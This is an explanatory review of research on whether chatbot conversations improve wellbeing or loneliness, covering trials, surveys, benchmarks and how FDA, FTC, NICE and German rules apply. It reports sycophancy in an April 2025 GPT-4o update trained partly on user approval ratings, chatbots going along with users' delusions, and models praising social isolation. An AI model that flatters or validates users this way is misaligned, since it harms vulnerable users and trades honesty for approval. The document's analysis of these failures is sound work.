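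Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. The trial shows only that one conversation about a problem was no better than one about a hobby. The paper's title, which states that following AI advice "does not improve their well-being", therefore goes further than the design allows.

Other gaps limit what the trial can show about everyday use. Each person had one conversation, whereas a regular user might benefit more with each piece of advice or come to depend on the assistant. Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported. Three weeks may also be too soon to see the benefits of some advice, since someone who starts looking for a better job will probably still be in the old one by then.

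### How often the advice was potentially harmful

Luettgau and colleagues trained a smaller language model to flag harmful replies so that GPT-4o could replace them before participants saw them. They later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one such reply. Instructions that stressed safety did not detectably lower the rate.

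A rate of about one person in a hundred is low for a single conversation, but if 50 million users of a popular product each had one such conversation, about 480,000 would see a potentially harmful reply. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers checked only what the filter had flagged. The professionals whose ratings were used to train the filter often disagreed about which advice was harmful.

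The researchers also looked for people whose mental health got worse. About 6% to 8% of each group moved into the clinical range on a short questionnaire for depression or anxiety, with no sign of a difference between groups. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose from 7% to about 12% or more. The trial also excluded the situation that worries people most, in which someone in distress talks to a chatbot for hours a day over several months.

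### Company for 15 minutes and for two weeks

Many people talk to chatbots for company more than for advice. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots designed to act as someone to talk to. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot significantly reduced loneliness, about as much as talking to another person did. A bot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly, and a deliberately useless one had no effect. This suggests that the relief came from something in the conversation and not just from 15 minutes of distraction.

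In another study from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people talked to the friendly bot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely. The paper also draws on user reviews of companion apps, which are weaker evidence because people who dislike an app may quit before reviewing it.

These experiments show that a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the moment, but not that talking to one every day makes a person less lonely in general. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, a preregistered trial led by Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn at the University of British Columbia, tested the effect of daily conversations over two weeks with 296 students in their first term. The students talked every day to "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

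Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. But by the end of the two weeks, those who talked to Sam were no less lonely than the journal group. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that they also felt less isolated than the journal group.

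Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to return that empathy to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Metko, summarizing the trial for the newsletter BrainPost, reports that the paired students first met in person. If so, part of the benefit may simply have come from making a new acquaintance on campus, which texting alone might not provide.

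With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.40 or more, so it may have missed a modest benefit from Sam. The researchers stress that they found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. Dunn also points out that students are surrounded by people they could talk to, and that a chatbot might help isolated people more.

### A daily conversation for four weeks

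The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. They ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than a control group that carried on as usual, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time with friends and family.

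The same people rated their AI conversations as pleasant. The trial didn't ask whether they thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, though Osmonbekov writes that they did. Its *Questionnaire* asked people in both groups how pleasant their personal conversations with AI were. The AI group gave higher ratings than the control group, in which only people who had chosen to have such conversations could rate them.

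The researchers had published their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, in January 2026, before the trial began. They set out competing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people reflect on their concerns or encourage rumination, and it might make them more sociable or replace time with others. The researchers named life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as the main outcomes, and promised to correct for testing several at once. The harms therefore appeared in outcomes they had chosen in advance, without having committed themselves to finding harm.

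The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and they could be very small. The plan assumed that 10,000 people would join and 20% would drop out, which would leave enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. On a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction with a standard deviation of 2, that difference is about an eighth of a point. With more than 12,000 people, the trial could detect slightly smaller differences.

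Uneven dropout can also create a false small effect more easily than a false large one. If contented people got bored with the daily conversations and quit, the AI group would look less happy at the end even if no one had changed. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout didn't differ between the groups, and the plan included a method for calculating how much uneven dropout could have distorted the main results.

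The comparison also does not show whether the AI itself was responsible. One group discussed its feelings and worries every day for four weeks and the other did not, so a month of writing about worries in a notebook might have had the same effect. Fréget told Osmonbekov that conversations with AI may sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. The extra dinners eaten alone fit that account, and mood is less likely to distort a count of dinners than a rating of loneliness.

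### Assigned use and chosen use

People usually choose to talk to a chatbot when they have something to say. The French participants had to find something personal to discuss every day, including those who would never have chosen to confide in an AI. That may have made the experience worse.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the five-minute text conversation much higher than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI generally had no significant advantage, though those assigned to it were somewhat more satisfied.

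The AI's replies were about equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference came from how people experienced them. This suggests that a trial that assigns people to use a chatbot could underestimate the benefit, or overestimate the harm, for people who seek one out. But Shi and colleagues measured ratings of a short conversation, and the French participants also rated their conversations well while becoming lonelier. Choosing the AI might make the conversation more enjoyable without changing what happens over the following month.

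Assigned use is the more relevant kind for judging a nudge. Fréget and colleagues' registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the treatment group as "nudged" to have daily conversations. If an assistant invited users each day to talk about their feelings, some would ignore the invitation and others would accept without much enthusiasm, as some of the French participants presumably did. The researchers planned to compare everyone they had asked with everyone they hadn't, whether or not people complied, which would estimate the average effect of the request itself. However, a paid participant is probably more likely to comply than someone who gets a notification.

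### More time with the chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is often cited as evidence that heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. In one of the personal prompts, the user asked ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for.

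The assigned version made little difference. People with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with a free choice of topic. None of these coefficients was larger than 0.04, which is tiny whether the unit is standard deviations or points on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale.

Time spent with the chatbot had a clearer link to the outcomes. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their answers at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for answers given before the breakup can't account for that. A 12-month study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely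 may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

Fang and colleagues also weakened the randomised comparisons by adjusting for how long people talked each day, which was about 4.4 minutes by text and 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice. The adjustment compares people who talked for equally long, but those people may differ between groups. Someone who types for six minutes a day is keener than most text users, whereas someone who spends six minutes with the expressive voice is typical of that group. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can create a false difference or hide a real one.

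The results also left out many participants. Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, report that 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded hundreds for skipping daily tasks and others for using the chatbot too little. The results therefore describe people who kept going and would miss anyone who stopped because the conversations made them feel worse.

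Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

### What the chatbot replaces

The benefit of a nudge depends partly on what it displaces. Researchers can't learn this from transcripts, but they can run a trial that takes the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software on their computers blocked more than 30 assistants.

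Compared with the one-day group, the people who went without AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their time at work, mood and broader psychological wellbeing didn't change detectably.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In about 8% of their comments on how their social lives had changed, people said that without ChatGPT they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So an assistant might make someone slightly lonelier by answering spreadsheet questions that a colleague would otherwise have answered.

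The result is fairly fragile. The effect on loneliness was significant at p = .028, and people who give up AI for two weeks can easily guess that the researchers expect their social lives to improve. Zhao and colleagues also report a lasting benefit of 0.16 two weeks after the trial, but by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group were missing from the survey. This difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance and could bias the later result in either direction.

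Even so, this trial and the French one had consistent results. In one, people who added personal conversations with AI became lonelier and ate more dinners alone. In the other, giving up AI made people less lonely, and they saw others more.

Talking to an AI may also change whom people want to talk to. Among participants assigned personal topics in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. The share who would choose AI barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people went on to confide less in their friends. They suggest that assistants should encourage users who bring up emotional matters to contact other people as well.

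### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared different things and measured them at different times.

| Trial | Groups compared | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Friendly bot, other bots and a human | After a 15-minute conversation | Less lonely, about as much as after talking to a human |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice and hobby chat | Two to three weeks after one conversation | No difference in wellbeing |
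| University of British Columbia | Chatbot, human peer and journal | After two weeks | Less lonely only with a human peer |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine versions of ChatGPT | After four weeks | Very small differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily AI conversation and usual behaviour | After four weeks | Lonelier and less satisfied with life |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Over two weeks | Less lonely without AI, no change in mood |

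The most favourable results come from asking people how they feel around the time of the conversation. The later surveys used different questions. In the French questionnaire, for example, people reported how lonely they had felt over the past two weeks. Suppose a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale for an hour. Their average over 16 waking hours falls by only about 0.13 points. Seeing a friend slightly less often could easily cancel out that gain.

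This would explain how people can enjoy every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month. A developer who asked users only whether each conversation had helped would not detect it.

The effects a trial can detect also depend on its comparison group. Luettgau's hobby group and nearly everyone in Fang's trial talked to a chatbot too, so any effect common to all such conversations would cancel out. People in Fréget's control group could use AI as they liked and only had to note each day whether they had discussed personal matters with it, so that trial could detect a harm that the other two would miss. The journal group in British Columbia had to write one personal sentence a day, and in that trial the chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness.

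What the chatbot encourages people to do may matter too. Cachia and colleagues found that students with the Flourish app, which prompts users to thank other people, were slightly less lonely after six weeks than students on a waitlist. A waitlist is a weak comparison, but a bot that encourages people to turn to their friends could plausibly have a different effect from one that keeps them talking to it.

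If chatbots do most of their harm by displacing human company, the harm should be smallest for people who have little company to lose. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare lonely people with others, and people who live as a couple with single people. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness, but doesn't mention a comparison group.

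## What surveys, usage data and user ratings can show

Trials of chatbots take weeks, and even the largest covered only about 12,000 people. The developer of a popular assistant records conversations, ratings and return visits from millions of users every day. These data come from ordinary use, which trials only imitate. But users mostly choose for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot or try an exercise, so the data rarely show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

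### Surveys taken once

*Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. The share who used social chatbots such as Replika ranged from 9% in Ireland to 18% in Italy. Users reported more psychological distress than non-users in all six countries, and more loneliness in every country except Finland and Ireland. In France, users also reported higher self-esteem.

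The chatbots may have made people unhappy, or unhappy people may have sought out chatbots. The second possibility is called reverse causation, and it explains why people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't. Another event, such as a divorce, could also lead to both distress and chatbot use. A single survey measures everything at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Iina Savolainen, one of the researchers, favoured reverse causation in *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025), saying that chatbot use may be a response to emotional or social difficulties.

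Summaries of such research often present a correlation as an effect. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports on 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion app. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, and those who used it that way had lower wellbeing. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) says that such users felt lonelier "after" seeking emotional support, which implies an order of events that a correlation can't establish. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

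### Following the same people for a year

Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, can show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

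A panel also lets researchers compare people with themselves. One common model is

L₂ − L = a(L₁ − L) + b(C₁ − C) + error,

where L₁ and L₂ are a person's loneliness in two successive surveys, C₁ is their chatbot use in the first, and L and C are their own usual levels. If b is above zero, people tend to become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. Someone who is always lonely and always a heavy user does not push b up, so lasting differences between people no longer distort the result.

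Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a question about how emotionally isolated people felt, more isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

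The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The broader measure is more stable, so it may have missed a small effect that the single question picked up, or the single question may have produced a chance result. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, but The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) told readers that research had given "a pretty clear no" to whether chatbots relieve loneliness.

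Panel surveys can't rule out causes that change between surveys. For example, drifting apart from a close friend could lead someone to confide in a chatbot and then to feel lonelier months later. Folk and Dunn checked for major events such as breakups and moves, which helps, but friends can drift apart without one. According to Hedrih, only 979 people completed all four surveys.

Another approach is to compare changes among people who start using a chatbot with changes among similar people who don't. The estimated effect is

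(users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before).

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied it to Reddit posts. People who took up AI companions wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more emotion and focused more on other people. They expressed more grief too, which suggests a problem with the comparison. Someone who seeks out an AI companion after a death would probably write more about grief and loneliness whatever the companion did.

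### A week of joy without a control group

The largest set of before-and-after data on small wellbeing exercises comes from the Big Joy Project, a free online programme. Each day for a week, participants receive a five- to ten-minute task, such as listing things they are grateful for, doing something kind or watching a video of Yosemite. In *Scaling a Brief Digital Well-Being Intervention (the Big Joy Project)*, Guevarra (2025) reports that average emotional wellbeing rose from 6.09 to 7.14 on a 0-to-10 scale, or by about 0.48 standard deviations. That is twice the average effect in the 34-country gratitude trial, but the project had no control group, and at least three things other than the exercises could have contributed to the rise.

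The first is regression to the mean. A person's score in a given week reflects both their usual state and that week's luck, and people with unusually low scores tend to have better luck the next time. If two scores correlate at r, and nothing else changes, then

expected change = (1 − r) × (average score − first score).

Suppose people joined because they felt low, and scored 1 point below the average for people like them. If scores a week apart have a correlation of 0.65, roughly what the project's results imply, these people would gain 0.35 points on average in a week without doing anything, which is a third of the reported improvement.

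Regression to the mean also affects claims about who benefits most. Guevarra found that people who started with lower wellbeing gained more, but regression to the mean would produce this result even if the tasks were useless. It doesn't explain as well why people with little money gained more than people with plenty, because scores in a persistently less happy group tend to return to that group's own average. That gap could reflect a real benefit, or it could arise because people who start near the maximum score of 10 have little room to improve.

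The second problem is that only 17,598 of the 48,789 people who consented (36%) completed both sets of wellbeing questions. If everyone else's wellbeing stayed the same, the average gain among all who consented would be 0.38 points instead of 1.05. It would be lower still if some people left because the tasks made them feel worse.

The third is expectation. Many participants came from film screenings and newsletters about joy, and they knew the purpose of the final questions. The researchers tried to limit this by presenting the project as a chance to find out which activities suited each person.

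About 400 people completed both surveys without recording any tasks, yet their wellbeing rose by 0.19 standard deviations, or 40% of the overall gain. Guevarra argues that the larger gain among people who did the tasks suggests that the tasks helped. They may have, but people who skipped every task may also have had a worse week, just as the staff who ignored the wellness programme in Illinois already differed from those who joined. For the same reason, the larger improvement among people who did more tasks is weak evidence that the tasks caused it.

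The paper acknowledges that it cannot support causal conclusions and calls for a randomised trial, although it also describes the programme as effective. In *Small, Easy Acts of Joy Mean Big Gains in Happiness*, Simon-Thomas says that more than 100,000 people have joined and that the team hopes to repeat the study with a control group. In a simple version, a randomly chosen half of the new participants would wait a week before starting. If as many people completed this trial as completed the original study, it could detect an effect of about 0.04. The trial would rule out regression to the mean as an explanation, but not participants' expectations. A follow-up a month later would be needed to show whether any benefit lasts.

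### When users liked a worse model

Developers can run randomised comparisons more easily than anyone else. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the old or new version of a product and compare the two groups. Reverse causation can't explain the result, but the test's usefulness depends on the outcome it measures.

An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

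The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the release, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' ratings over the testers' concerns. It completed the release on a Friday, noticed a problem over the weekend, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

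Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert testers' judgement more weight, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations. These changes make another sycophantic release less likely, but none specifically requires OpenAI to find out how users are doing weeks later.

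The A/B tests probably measured approval correctly. But a user who wants to send a furious email to their manager may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that encourages it, then later regret sending the email. In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that developers should offer a mode that they train and evaluate on later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals. They acknowledge that these outcomes are difficult to observe and to trace back to particular replies. If someone feels better after 200 conversations, a developer can't easily tell which ones helped.

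Ratings are also less informative about some qualities than others. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, people comparing models declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety.

Engagement data, such as how often people return, are harder still to interpret. Someone who opens an assistant every night may be keeping up a useful habit or avoiding their friends, and someone who stops using it may have given up on it or no longer need it.

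### Grading the replies

Researchers can also grade what the model says. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, meaning and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer. For the rest, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?", other AI models grade the reply against a rubric. The best of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100, below the target of 90.

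That score depends on a contested view of a good life. The benchmark combines the seven areas with a geometric mean, so one low score reduces the total sharply, and o3 scored only 43 for faith. Without the faith area, its total would be about 78.

The AI graders also rewarded replies from models that knew very little. The table compares four models on health.

| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Graders' score for advice (0–100) |
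|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78% | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 88 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did about as well on the factual questions as random guessing among four options, but its advice got a higher grade than GPT-4o's. The advice questions may be easier, but a reply can also sound caring and sensible without being reliable.

HumaneBench tests models on 800 scenarios, from everyday advice to emotional crises. HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports that scores rose by an average of 17% when the models received explicit instructions to behave humanely. Rumage (2025) reports that instructions could easily push models into manipulative or harmful replies too. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and an app that gives the same model different instructions may behave quite differently.

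A warm reply can still be unhelpful or harmful. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), instructions to be more supportive raised models' empathy scores, but the most supportive instructions cut their scores for constructive help by about a quarter. When a user asked for encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies praised the isolation as strength.

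Most of these tests grade one reply at a time. ImpactBench, which researchers at MIT and other universities launched in October 2026, grades whole conversations in which an AI model plays the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports results from 48,540 of these conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. In one conversation, a model gave balanced advice about a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

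MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the benchmark's scores come from stress tests and do not measure effects on users. Hilliard and colleagues likewise say that showing whether people flourish would require following them over time. A model may explain perfectly how to write a gratitude list, but this won't help a user who never writes one or for whom the exercise doesn't work. Developers could test whether higher benchmark scores lead to greater wellbeing by randomly assigning users to high- or low-scoring models and comparing the two groups a month later.

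### Rare harms and patterns of use

Observation is better than trials at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 2,302 people, the size of the British advice trial, has about a 21% chance of including at least one case. Among 50 million users, there would be about 5,000 cases. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of people whose delusions grew over days or weeks of conversation, some of whom ended up in hospital or jail. In one case, the user asked the chatbot for a sanity check, and it continued the story.

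Counting such cases does not show how many the chatbot caused. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a similar crisis each year anyway. A developer with 50 million users would then expect 50,000 crises a year unrelated to its product, and could easily overlook another 5,000 caused by it. Transcripts help because they show whether the model's replies encouraged or questioned a delusion. If the replies agree with a frightened user's suspicions, the developer can fix that without first estimating how often it leads to a hospital stay.

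Surveys and logs are also the best source on who uses assistants and what they use them for, provided that researchers look closely at the answers. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes a survey of 1,599 Danish students, 14.6% of whom reported "friend-like" conversations with chatbots. The researchers read the students' descriptions and found that only 2.4% of the sample had had social or emotionally supportive conversations. A developer could read its logs just as closely to count how often its assistant suggests a gratitude list to someone who only wanted to complain, and then recruit such users for a trial.

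## What regulators and AI developers now require

The main rules in the United States, Britain, Germany and the EU don't require the developer of a general-purpose assistant to run such a trial before the assistant suggests a gratitude list. Regulators ask for evidence of benefit mainly when a company offers a treatment for an illness, advertises a health benefit or wants a health service to pay for its product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions telling their models to respect users' deeper interests, but those instructions don't include a test of whether users end up better off.

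### Wellness claims and medical claims

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes software if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The agency explains how it applies this distinction in *General Wellness*, a policy it revised in January 2026.

Under this policy, a company may say that its product promotes relaxation, helps manage stress, boosts self-esteem or improves the flow of "qi" energy. The policy does not cover claims that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. A company can mention a disease if it says only that healthy habits may help people live well with it. The FDA gives the example of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety".

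Under the FDA's policy, a claim that a habit helps with a named disease must be generally accepted by doctors and scientists, as shown by peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional bodies. The policy requires no evidence for a claim about stress or self-esteem. The FDA adds that including a product in the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

The product must also be low risk. It can't be invasive or implanted, or involve a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples are all physical dangers, such as laser burns and infections. A broad reading of these criteria might also exclude an app that makes people ruminate or withdraw from their friends.

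The 2026 revision mainly affects wearables, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). A wristband can now estimate blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker has validated the readings. The maker of a gratitude app, however, does not need evidence that gratitude helps.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. A company can show that intent through its statements, the product's design or the way it distributes the product, according to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A developer that doesn't offer its assistant as a treatment will therefore usually stay outside the device rules, even if many users treat the assistant as a therapist. The research institute Data & Society objected to this gap in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative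 AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), saying that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid regulation.

The FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

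### What an FDA committee wanted from an AI therapist

In November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about generative AI for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults who have major depression and are not in therapy. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

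Many people in trials of behavioural treatments improve on a placebo, so the FDA's briefing paper for the meeting stressed the choice of comparison group. Companies typically give that group a sham or alternative activity that matches the device in appearance, time spent and everything else except the therapeutic element.

The committee thought that waitlists "may not be ideal" for these trials, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The published trial of Therabot used a waitlist, so it would fall short of this standard. Members also wanted researchers to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, to exclude as few kinds of patient as possible, and to count how often the chatbot missed signs of danger.

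The FDA then asked how the answers would change if the company sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, or extended it to several conditions related to sadness. In the last version, the user feels sad but has no diagnosis and hasn't seen a clinician, like many people who confide in ChatGPT. The committee rated this version the riskiest and said it would need to meet a very high standard of evidence.

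This advice doesn't bind the FDA, and it concerns products that companies present as treatments. A general assistant could have much the same conversation with a sad user without meeting any of these standards, as long as its developer doesn't intend it to diagnose or treat anyone.

### Advertising a health benefit

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising, including for health apps. Unlike the FDA, it takes the same approach to every health-related claim, whether or not the claim names a disease. Its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which FTC staff issued in late 2022, calls for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". For a health benefit, this generally means randomised trials in people. A wellness app that the FDA leaves alone may still need a trial before its maker can advertise a health benefit.

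The FTC also describes what makes a trial convincing:

- The comparison group should ideally receive a placebo or sham.
- Researchers should register the trial and choose its main outcomes in advance.
- If they measure several outcomes, they should report all of them and correct for the number of tests.
- The analysis should include people who dropped out.
- The trial should run long enough to support any suggestion that the benefit lasts.
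- The benefit should be large enough to matter to consumers.

If the makers of Flourish advertised that the app "improves wellbeing", and the FTC treated that as a health claim, their six-week waitlist trial might not be enough to support the claim. The Big Joy Project had no comparison group, so it would be even weaker evidence for such a claim.

The FTC does not accept users' testimony as proof that a product works. In one of its examples, an advertisement accurately reports that more than 75% of surveyed customers noticed an improvement in their memory. That survey would not substantiate a claim that the product improves memory, and the Flourish students' own accounts of feeling better would not substantiate a claim that Flourish helped them.

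Evidence for a general activity may not support a specific product. In one FTC example, a medical institution recommends regular mental stimulation, and a company cites the recommendation to sell its online brain training. The company still has to test its own programme. By the same reasoning, trials of paper gratitude diaries may not be enough to support advertising for a chatbot that delivers the exercise.

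A company that writes "may help" could satisfy the FDA and still mislead consumers in the FTC's view. The FDA's wellness policy requires companies to use almost exactly those words when they mention a disease. The FTC considers "may" and "helps" inadequate qualifiers, because consumers tend to hear a promise of the benefit.

It is less clear how strictly the FTC can insist on randomised trials. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, and NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) reports that the agency later said not every health claim needs such a trial. In a case against Bayer, the FTC's expert demanded a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of the company's exact product, but the court sided with Bayer, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*.

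These rules apply to how companies market their products, so they would cover OpenAI if it advertised that ChatGPT makes people happier. They apply less clearly when ChatGPT tells a user that research links gratitude to happiness. That statement is more likely to influence the user, but it isn't obviously advertising, since OpenAI doesn't sell gratitude lists.

In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a newer proposal that might cover such conversations. Under the proposed policy, as described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer a system toward "unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. According to the FTC's announcement, the policy targets ideological distortion and state laws such as Colorado's.

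Read literally, though, the theory could cover an assistant that its developer had secretly trained to push users toward habits they never asked about. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the developer might avoid the problem by being open about the model's aims. The developer would have to tell users that the assistant was steering them, but wouldn't have to show that the steering helped.

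### Apps that a health service pays for

European health systems often ask companies for evidence before using or paying for their apps. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on what is worth buying. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated 2022) sorts products by what they do.

In NICE's framework, Tier A covers software that helps the health service run, such as staff rotas. Tier B covers tools that help people look after their own health, including health diaries and programmes that promote healthy habits. Tier C covers tools that diagnose, treat or guide care, and the requirement to show effectiveness applies mainly to this tier. A gratitude diary for the general public would probably belong in Tier B, but it would move to Tier C if its maker offered it to patients as a treatment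 for depression. The framework doesn't apply to a person who opens ChatGPT at home, because the health service didn't choose that tool.

Germany goes further by letting doctors prescribe apps, which public health insurers pay for. The regulator, BfArM, has up to three months to assess each application. The maker must show a "positive healthcare effect", meaning the app improves patients' health or their ability to deal with their disease. The proof must come from a comparative study in patients with a recognised diagnosis, so an app that aims only to make healthy people happier doesn't qualify.

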